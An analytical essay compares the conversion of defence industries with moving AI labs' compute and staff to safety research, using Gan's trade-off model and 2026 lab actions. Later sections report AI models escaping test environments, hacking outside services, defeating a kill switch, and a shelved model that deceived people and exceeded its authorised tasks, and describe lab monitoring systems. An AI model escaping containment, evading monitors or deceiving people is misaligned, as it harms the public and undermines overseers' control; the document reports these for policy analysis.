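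Modest help could get defence workers into new jobs. In the early 1970s, a federal programme offered unemployed defence scientists and engineers career advice, retraining and grants for job searches and moving. It helped 34,000 of them find work for $28 million, or about $820 each. Markusen and Hill call this result fairly good, but note that the programme reached only a small percentage of those who had lost their jobs. An attempt to place aerospace engineers in local government was less successful, partly because many did not want to move.

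Research laboratories had mixed results. The patent studies show that their scientists could produce civilian inventions, but the laboratories went back to weapons when weapons funding returned. The general conclusion that conversion failed therefore applies mostly to production plants. Money, land and many of the people went to other uses, though not always the ones advocates of conversion intended.

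### How far can one trust the cases?

Few conversions are well documented, and there are fewer independent accounts than there seem to be. *Defense Companies* relies heavily on a single chapter by Robert DeGrasse in Lynch's collection for its accounts of Boeing, Rohr, Raytheon and Ingalls, so agreement between the two books on these companies is mostly not independent evidence.

Researchers also have no common measure of success. Bergstrom's success rates for American and Russian projects are not comparable, and a third figure differs from both. In a 1991 survey of executives at 125 American defence companies, half said they had tried a commercial venture in the previous five years, and half of those reported a success. But the survey apparently counted the purchase of existing civilian firms, which is diversification rather than conversion.

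The data are worse outside the United States. The OECD found that European countries calculated their figures differently. Earle and Komarov's *Measuring Defense Conversion in Russian Industry* found remarkably little quantitative information on how far Russia's military production had changed.

Markusen and Hill argue that the pessimists rely on "the record of losers, not winners", because a company that converts completely stops being a defence contractor and is no longer counted. One of their examples is Kavlico, a California company that once earned 85 percent of its revenue from missile sensors and later made advanced car parts. Another is Acurex, which worked on rocket combustion in 1964 and on civilian solar technology by 1981.

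This criticism is fair, so the true success rate is probably higher than Weidenbaum thought. But a list of successes chosen by supporters of conversion has the same fault in reverse. One of their examples is the former naval ordnance plant where Harley-Davidson works. A second company's use of the building is not evidence that the original company or its workforce converted.

### What did the successes share?

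Five conditions recur in the successful conversions: a paying customer, authority over investment, the loss of the old market, transferable skills, and enough time and money. Each has at least one clear exception. Since the list comes from the same few cases it is meant to explain, the conditions are best treated as hypotheses to test on new cases, including AI labs.

#### A paying customer for the new work

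Grumman built mail vans for the Postal Service, and the laboratories at Fort Detrick worked for the National Cancer Institute. Both customers had decided what they wanted and had the money to pay for it. The Lucas stewards had designs that might have sold, but nobody had promised to buy them.

Boeing's rail cars are the main evidence that initial orders are not enough for a conversion to succeed. Boeing had federally funded orders from three cities, but no customer that would keep ordering the same cars. Whether a customer keeps buying may therefore matter more than its first order, especially when the customer is a government that can change its policy after an election.

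#### Authority over investment

The War Production Board had this kind of authority over the carmakers in 1942, and the Lucas stewards never had it over their company.

But authority helps only if the people who hold it want conversion. The Soviet government controlled its arms factories more completely than any Western ministry did. According to Command Economies Research's *Conversion of Military Industry to Civilian Production in the USSR* (1992), a study for the Pentagon, the government intended its conversion policy to preserve as much of the military complex as possible, above all its research establishment, skilled workers and managers.

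#### Loss of the old market

Companies that could go back to weapons usually did, as Ingalls and General Electric's missile division did under Reagan. The cancer centre at Fort Detrick, where a return to weapons work was not possible, has lasted more than fifty years.

Losing the military market does not create a civilian one, as the experience of Russian factories after 1992 showed. General Dynamics also lost much of its military market and simply got smaller. Some companies built up civilian work while the military was still buying. Sundstrand, for example, made most of its shift before the Cold War ended. But large contractors were strongly tempted to wait for the next military build-up, and in the United States one usually came.

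#### Transferable skills

The better ventures stayed close to what the company could already do. Grumman knew how to work aluminium and made truck bodies from it. In the early 1990s, military aircraft makers repaired airliners and built sections of them. General Electric's missile division required, among other things, that it have a significant technical advantage in any civilian project it chose. This rule seems to have worked better than Rohr's wish to transform public transport.

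The French shipyards are the exception, because the yards that looked easier to convert did worse. Companies can also easily overestimate how similar two products are. Buses looked simple to aerospace engineers, who had not accounted for potholes. The skills that mattered most were often ones companies did not think of as skills, such as keeping costs down, knowing what customers would tolerate, and repairing products cheaply after sale.

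#### Enough time and money

Chicago's rail cars worked because the contract allowed time to test them, and Raytheon could wait two decades for the microwave oven because it had other income. Ventures that had to show a profit quickly tended to cut corners or close.

More time did not help AlliedSignal, which spent fifteen years in a market that never paid well. How much money a venture needs also depends on who runs it. The six engineers who left General Electric to found Environment One paid $20,000 and a 4.5 percent royalty for the rights to their pollution monitor and a sewage pump. Sales of these products would have been too small to interest General Electric, but they kept the new company going for more than twenty years.

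## How much of an AI lab's capacity could be moved to safer work?

Most of what an AI lab owns would keep its value if the lab turned to safer work. A lab that wants to do more safety research already has the chips, the models and many of the people. It can also use the results itself, because it needs to know whether its models are safe to release. An arms maker that wanted to convert, by contrast, had to find a civilian product, learn to make it cheaply and persuade someone to buy it.

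Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much capacity could be moved. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of that, according to Gan. The other 73 percent or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Some of this was already safety research, and a lab that stopped improving its models would eventually lose customers. Even so, Anthropic could have increased its safety research several times over while still serving all its paying customers.

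### Compute

If Anthropic's compute is "a single, fungible pool", as the company calls it in its prospectus, the same chip can train a model one day and answer customers' questions the next. Managers would then probably need to do little more to give a safety team more compute than change the priorities in the job-scheduling software that Forlini describes, whereas Boeing took about four years to move into rail cars.

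An AI lab can change how it uses its compute more easily than how much it pays for it. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that Anthropic typically contracts for compute 12 to 18 months ahead. They compare the company to an airline that must pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full.

Moving chips to safety research means giving up the work they would otherwise have done, which is a large loss when chips are scarce. Anthropic's commitments to pay for chips can obscure this loss, because its bill is the same however it uses them. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, so it is unlikely to think of its existing chips as spare.

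Anthropic's warning about poorly suited infrastructure concerns leased and dedicated equipment. Gan's example is equipment built for training, once the training is over. The poor fit should matter little for safety research, which also involves training models, running them many times and examining their internals. It would matter more if a lab stopped building frontier models and made low-risk products instead, because a translation service doesn't need a huge cluster built to train a single model. But another lab would probably rent the cluster, and the chips would return to capability research.

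### Models, tools and money

In October 2026, OpenAI showed how quickly a lab can point a model at a new kind of work. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 math problems and published 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Each result took on average about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the company's chatbot, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

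Such work can cost very little. By August, an internal version of OpenAI's next major model had solved ten open problems in fields from geometry to cryptography. Generating the text the model used to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI had earlier used a general-purpose model, rather than a special mathematical one, to solve a problem that had been open for 80 years, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

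A new set of written instructions can switch a general-purpose model to different work, but could not change what a weapons factory made. By this measure, the model has very low asset specificity, perhaps lower than anything an arms maker owned except cash.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, however. A computer can check a proof line by line, and OpenAI's model wrote its August proofs in a form that allowed this. The October run apparently yielded nothing publishable on most of the 4,000 problems, but failures do little harm when successes are easy to recognise. Safety research seldom has such a check. If one model reports that another is not deceiving its users, no proof checker can confirm it, and the first model may have the same fault as the second. The mathematics results are therefore good evidence that a lab can move its models to a new field cheaply, but weaker evidence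 that the models would do reliable work on safety.

Engineers use mostly the same tools for safety research as for making models more capable, including software to run experiments, store data and test models. Money is even easier to redirect, but a lab may have promised much of it to chip suppliers for years ahead.

### Staff

A capability researcher who moves to safety research can keep the same employer, models and computing tools, and often the same colleagues. Safety research also uses many of the same skills, such as designing experiments, training models and finding out why a result looks wrong. Defence engineers who moved to civilian work had a harder time because they had to learn what bus passengers would tolerate and how to keep costs down.

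Some well-known researchers have moved to safety work. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, who helped start the modern boom in neural networks with a 2012 image-recognition system, became joint head of an OpenAI team on controlling very capable AI. In 2024, John Schulman, who developed one of the most widely used methods for training AI by trial and error, left OpenAI for Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He left Anthropic after about six months and joined a new AI company.

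These cases suggest that the technical skills carry over, but people who choose to switch are probably better suited to the work than those a manager would reassign. Senior researchers can also pick their problems and attract good colleagues.

Judgement about which problems matter may carry over less well. Capability researchers usually try to raise a score, such as the share of programming tasks a model completes. A safety researcher may be looking for behaviour that a model shows once in a million conversations, or only when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. If a test finds few cases of bad behaviour, the model may be safe or the test may be poor. Someone who has spent years improving scores might be very good at reducing the number of cases found without making the model safer.

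A lab could probably reassign many of its engineers within weeks, but it might struggle to find enough people to choose their projects. Arms makers such as Boeing-Vertol had a worse problem, because most of their production workers had no role in the new business.

### Gan's model of the trade-off

Even if a lab can move its compute easily, it still has to decide what to give up. Gan models a lab that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. Gan assumed these shares, basing them loosely on what Anthropic has disclosed.

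The model follows the lab from the point where AI can take over its programming to the point where AI outperforms the best human experts. If the lab keeps its starting shares, which Gan calls full speed, this takes 18 months. The pace of progress at any moment is

pace = φ × (x × K)^ε

where x is the share of compute in capability research and K is the lab's total compute, so x × K is the compute that capability research actually gets. φ stands for how productive that compute is, which rises tenfold along the way as better models speed up the research. The exponent ε is an elasticity, a measure of how strongly the pace responds to compute.

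Gan sets ε to one half, so the pace scales with the square root of compute. A lab that halves its research share slows to about 71 percent of its earlier pace (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). Total compute in the model doubles every six months, but because of the square root, the lab's research capacity doubles only every twelve months.

#### Moving ten points to safety research

Suppose the lab moves ten percentage points from capability research to safety research and keeps the share for customers unchanged. The shares become 40, 15 and 45 percent, which triples safety research's share. Calculating the new finishing date takes four steps.

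1. The research share falls to 40/50, or 0.8, of what it was. The square root of 0.8 is 0.894, so at any given date and level of capability the lab advances at about 89 percent of its former pace.
2. At full speed, the research capacity the lab has used by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. At month 18 this comes to 2^1.5 − 1 = 1.828, which is the amount needed to finish.
3. The slowed lab gets only 0.894 units of progress for each unit it used to get. It must therefore wait until 2^(t/12) − 1 reaches 1.828/0.894 = 2.044.
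4. That happens when 2^(t/12) = 3.044. The base-2 logarithm of 3.044 is 1.606, and 12 × 1.606 = 19.3 months.

Putting 19.3 months back into the formula gives the amount needed, since 2^(19.3/12) − 1 is about 2.05, and 0.894 times that is 1.83. The factor φ drops out because both versions of the lab pass through the same levels of capability and get the same help from their models at each level. The same steps give 22.1 months for a lab that halves its research share, which is also Gan's figure.

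Cutting capability research by a fifth therefore delays the lab by about five and a half weeks. The delay is this short partly because compute is growing, so the slowed lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages. If the lab's compute stayed constant, the same cut would stretch 18 months to 20.1. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that redirection will slow AI down, because a lab that keeps buying chips makes up much of the lost time. It also means that a lab worried about its competitors could greatly increase its safety research without losing much of its lead.

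#### What happens to the risk

In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI. At full speed, its probability is 75 percent. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range that starts at 25 percent. Both figures are judgements, and every result below depends on them.

Safety research lowers the risk by building up knowledge, which reduces the danger at every later stage. Gan compares policies that cost customers the same total amount of service, about 2.1 months' worth at the average rate for the period:

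| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Probability of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | none |
| Customers give up compute, at a constant rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | none |
| Capability research gives up compute, at a constant rate | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |
| Customers give up compute, mostly early | 50% | over a third, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% | none |

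The policy that takes compute from capability research is very close to the worked example. Customers lose as much under this policy as under the others only if they could not use the chips freed when capability research ends.

The lowest probability in the table, 51 percent, comes from doing safety research early. The lab starts by putting more than a third of its compute into safety research, then cuts that share back to 5 percent by the midpoint of the capability scale. Knowledge gained early protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less because the early models are less useful to them.

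If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same approach reduces it to 14 percent. Gan adds up the risk month by month into a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Going from 75 to 51 percent cuts H by about half, and so does going from 25 to 14. The model therefore suggests how much a given policy might reduce the danger relative to full speed, but not how large the danger is.

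Even the relative reduction depends on a guess about how well safety research works. Gan set its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, and acknowledges that this makes safety research productive. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the AI reaches its highest level. When Gan let the danger continue after that, a policy with a similar cost to customers still left the probability above 99 percent.

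### Who should give up the compute?

Taking compute from capability research spares customers a cut in service but makes them wait longer for better models. In Gan's model, it also delays the point when capability research is finished and its chips become free. That second delay is a large loss if customers could use all those chips at once, and in that case the baseline favours taking compute from customers. If they could use none of them, some compute should come from capability research too.

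The answer also depends on the share of compute that capability research already uses. When that share is large, each percentage point taken from it causes less delay. Gan calculates that above 64 percent, the compute for the extra safety research should come from capability research, however many chips customers could use later.

Anthropic's 73 percent is above that level, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take its extra safety compute from capability research. But the figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share may be below 64 percent, as OpenAI's was in 2025.

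Gan's conclusion about Anthropic seems sensible for another reason, which the model leaves out. The model measures the service customers lose but doesn't include prices. A real lab that turned away paying customers would have less money for chips, including the ones it wanted for safety research. However, a lab that slows its capability research may lose its lead. The model accounts for rivals only by requiring that no capability arrive more than 12 months late, and doesn't consider what a rival would do in the meantime.

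Which source of compute sacrifices the least value also depends on how much is moved. If a lab takes a little compute from customers, they lose only their least valuable uses, but each further cut does more harm. In the baseline, once customers give up about 30 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value in any case. A government that wanted a very large shift to safety research would therefore have to slow frontier AI development, even if it had hoped to avoid doing so.

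### When safety research advances capability

The model treats safety research and capability research as separate, but in practice they overlap. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a method for training an AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off the commercial race.

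Overlap of this kind makes redirection less effective at slowing frontier progress. If some of the ten points of capacity moved in the worked example also improved the models' abilities, the delay would be shorter than 1.3 months.

Gan tests this for a regulator who has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In ten of the thirteen versions of the model, safety research does not advance capability, and the regulator does almost as well as one who knew everything in advance, with a gap of at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe probability at the standard budget. In the versions where it does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because an informed regulator would have seen that safety research was causing less delay and demanded more of it. So it may be more useful to find out how much the two kinds of research overlap than exactly how productive safety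 research is. But Gan assumes the overlap rather than measuring it, and one famous example doesn't show how common it is.

#### Telling the two apart

The chips in a data centre look the same whatever they are doing, whereas a visitor to an arms plant can see whether it is making tanks or buses. Cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, as Gan notes, but that does not reveal the purpose. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can look identical from outside to training one to write better code.

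Labs do not keep very good records of how they divide their capacity. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, but the estimate relies on employees' best-effort labels. The company says in its prospectus that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Such labels would become less reliable if anything important depended on them. A lab with a legal quota for safety research would have a reason to count borderline projects towards it. Figures for the civilian share of Soviet arms factories' output were misleading even though civilian goods such as refrigerators were easy to identify. An auditor with access to a lab's plans might do better to ask whether the lab would have run a project anyway to improve a product. The auditor would still have to judge the lab's intentions, and would know much less than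 the lab.

### Does more compute buy more safety?

In Gan's model, tripling the compute share for safety research doesn't triple what the lab learns. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns by watching the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Learning per month, relative to the start, is therefore

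0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05)

where s is the safety share. At 15 percent this comes to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.73, or about 1.37. The worked example thus buys 37 percent more safety knowledge each month with three times the share of compute. If nine tenths of the learning needed no dedicated compute, tripling the share would raise learning by only about 7 percent.

Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, and this matters for policy. The AI Futures Project has proposed that independent assessors hold each company's risk of catastrophe below a fixed level, for example 1 percent a month. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), shows that a regulator cannot promise both such a strict ceiling and a limit on delay without knowing that safety research has some minimum productivity. If the research goes too slowly, the lab will not have learned enough by the deadline.

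The case for taking the compute from capability research is also weaker if safety research is unproductive. In the baseline, slower progress gives safety researchers extra time, which lowers the risk more than the longer exposure to dangerous models raises it. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, taking the compute from customers would reduce the risk more.

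The model also leaves out researchers, so extra compute produces knowledge at the same rate whether or not anyone has a good experiment to run. A real safety team that suddenly received three times the compute might spend some of it repeating earlier experiments at a larger scale. In time, AI models may be able to design and run much of the research themselves, which would make staff less of a limit but leave people relying on the AI models' own judgement about safety.

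### Easy to move back

A lab that is easy to redirect toward safer work is also easy to turn back, because neither change requires rebuilding anything. A company that can assign chips to safety research in an afternoon can take them away just as quickly. A model that has spent a month looking for flaws in other models can go back to improving its successor when given a different prompt.

Converting an arms plant was slower in both directions. Once a company had sold its machine tools and its workers had left, returning to weapons took money and time. Firms that kept their old equipment, as the American carmakers did during the war, could go back much faster. An AI lab can always go back quickly too, because a trained model is a set of files that the company can keep indefinitely at almost no cost.

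Redirection has to last, but a lab's announcement of a shift to safety research shows only what the lab currently intends. An arms maker that scrapped its production line gave much stronger evidence of its plans, even if scrapping it was a mistake.

A temporary shift to safety work can still do some lasting good. The safety team keeps what it learned before the chips go back to their earlier use, and other labs can use the findings too if the team publishes them. Gan recommends early safety research for other reasons, but it would also preserve some of the benefit if the shift is reversed, though some methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones.

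### Rising demand

An arms maker with falling orders might think even a mediocre civilian product worth trying, because its machines and workers would otherwise stand idle. AI labs don't have idle capacity like this. Between January and September 2026 Anthropic took in $33.2 billion, compared with $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Customers or capability researchers also want every chip it moves to safety research.

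Low asset specificity also has a drawback, because safer work has to compete with the many other possible uses of a general-purpose chip. A submarine yard that loses its navy contract has few other bidders, so a government can redirect it fairly cheaply if it can find the yard something useful to do. Low specificity makes an AI lab cheaper to redirect, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to redirect it.

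Demand could fall. Most of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If many of them did so at once, the company would have idle chips that it could give to safety researchers while losing almost no business. But it would still have to pay for those chips with much less revenue, and might prefer to rent them to a competitor.

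## How far have AI labs redirected themselves?

An AI lab's leaders can move chips and staff to safety research without waiting for a customer or a new law. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's leaders promised to do this. They announced a team for superintelligence alignment, the problem of controlling AI that is far more intelligent than people, and wrote that they were "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The team's goal was to solve the problem within four years.

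### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 and none that it bought afterwards. If the company's compute had doubled every year, that fifth would have been only 1.25 percent of the total by 2027.

The team apparently never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. Fortune reported this in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and added that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. Nobody had told the team how to count the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the end of that period.

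Sutskever and his co-leader, Jan Leike, both resigned that month. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances, but Leike said much the same in public. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI did redirect some capacity. The team published research on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and the company offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. But the pledge had no timetable, and nobody outside the company could check or enforce it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates voluntary commitments by labs the weakest in design, although they are what governs the most capable systems in practice.

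Labs still publish very little about how much they spend on safety. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week in 2026, which seems to be the only recent figure of its kind. Since the company also uses compute to serve customers, safety's share of its total compute was smaller. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable figure.

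### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that engineers had noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had "critical" cyber abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

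OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing.

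Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the slowdown as a shift of resources towards safety. That was partly true. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers did substantial work to isolate the company's research systems from the internet, and that safety and alignment projects moved first to the more secure systems. Many other projects involving Astra simply had to wait to be moved.

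The most lasting change was in monitoring. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools, such as the ability to run code. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI models to investigate. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

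OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers. Unlike the 20 percent in the 2023 pledge, this is a share of the monitored work, not of the company's compute. With a fixed number of chips, a 20 percent overhead leaves room for 1/1.2, or about 83 percent, of the earlier work. If all of a lab's capability research carried that overhead, Gan's square-root rule would put its pace at about 91 percent of what it was. The real effect is smaller, since much of the research needs no such monitoring and OpenAI keeps adding chips. Still, some compute now goes to safety for as long as the monitoring requirement lasts, so this comes closer to redirection than the pause did.

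A second pause followed a month later. On 20 September a research model got through a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet, and a kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It moved this work to an offline environment and had its strongest models attack the defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program) and new routes to the internet.

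Those models did useful defensive work, and OpenAI can keep using them for it. But it wanted the stronger defences so that it could resume frontier training, which it did after eleven days. No law had required it to stop training, though its leaders had little choice after two escapes.

#### A shelved release and safety cases

In late September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

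A lab that shelves a model loses sales, but shelving it doesn't determine how the lab uses its research chips next. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Some of its staff presumably worked on alignment in the meantime, and that work also gave the company a product to sell.

OpenAI's plan for safety cases could have a longer-lasting effect. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

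If OpenAI applied such a rule strictly, a training run would have to wait until the safety work was finished. Managers who wanted the run to start would have a reason, which they lacked in 2023, to move people and chips to safety. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company also required a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. But a company that both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough can lower the standard when it is in a hurry.

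### The two pacing essays

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most direct call for restraint by the head of a lab. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, largely because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned group of AI agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet.

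Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models can, so he argued that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted to slow the growth of capabilities without halting training, and proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
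2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei and made the same commitment. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details needed work. Employees at several labs have also called for pacing in an open letter.

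Six days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist had asked for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Some of that work may have been safety research, but the figure hardly suggests that OpenAI was slowing down.

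A future pledge like OpenAI's would be much easier to check if outside evaluators were allowed to report what they saw, though evaluators don't reassign any chips themselves.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done on its own. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's files from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would postpone the run again if necessary.

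Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they thought their model slightly understated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Both could be right, because a six-week delay can hurt a company a lot commercially while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so the run that starts in January can probably use what its researchers have learned since November. In Gan's model, by comparison, moving a fifth of a lab's capability compute to safety research delays the lab by about five and a half weeks. The two models differ too much to compare precisely, but they suggest that how a lab divides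 its compute day to day matters more than when it starts one run.

Anthropic's chips were probably still in use during the pause, though this is harder to establish. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), suspected that the company had just finished pretraining other models and would now use the compute for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. In reply to the idea that the pause was only a delay, another commenter, RogerDearnaley, said that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. If so, that move is the clearest example of redirection in these cases, and it would matter more than the six-week pause, provided the researchers stay in safety.

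#### The waiting period and the release pause

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lotz describes this as an experiment. The wait restricts only capability research, so for two weeks Anthropic's safety researchers could use a better model than its capability researchers can. Few other measures make favoring safety work part of a lab's routine.

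Lifland expects this rule to slow AI progress more than the pretraining delay would. If Anthropic followed it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

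Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause protects the public from misuse of these models, but it may do little to slow progress at the frontier, because a lab can still use its unreleased models for its own research.

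Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put some of its capacity to defensive use in April 2026. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that could repair important software, rather than releasing the model generally. These organisations included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 others also received access.

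Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. The model found thousands of serious flaws. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. But when Anthropic announced the project, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the flaws the model had found. People still had to check each report and write a fix that didn't break anything else.

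The project met some of the conditions behind successful arms conversions. The partners wanted the work done, it suited what the model could already do, and Anthropic had authority over who could use it. But $100 million is less than 2 percent of what the company spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and because that figure is based on customers' prices, the cost to Anthropic was probably much lower.

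Anthropic did not cut capability research to make room for Glasswing. The model's cyber skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so the project was a safer use of a model that Anthropic had built anyway. In arms-industry terms, the company had diversified. Glasswing's main benefit was to give defenders a head start.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case, describing a brief "defender's window" before attackers get comparable tools. The length of that window depends on how quickly other developers catch up. OpenAI has also warned that a few American labs are unlikely to keep frontier cyber abilities to themselves for long.

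### The problem of rivals

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace but cannot slow the others. If one lab moves half its researchers to safety work, its customers may go to a competitor, which can use the revenue to buy more chips. Researchers who prefer capability work may also join that competitor.

The best closed models have only a small lead over open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so nobody can recall them if they prove dangerous. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. A six-week delay would use up about half that lead. Amodei estimated that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

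This argument is strongest for a lab acting alone over a long period. Over a few months, rivals may not be able to take up much of the work, because chips are scarce and they are already using all they can get. Followers also learn from the leader's models and published methods, so slowing the leader may slow them a little. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training in the second half of 2026, and neither seems to have lost its place at the frontier, but that period is too short to show what a lab would lose from a lasting redirection.

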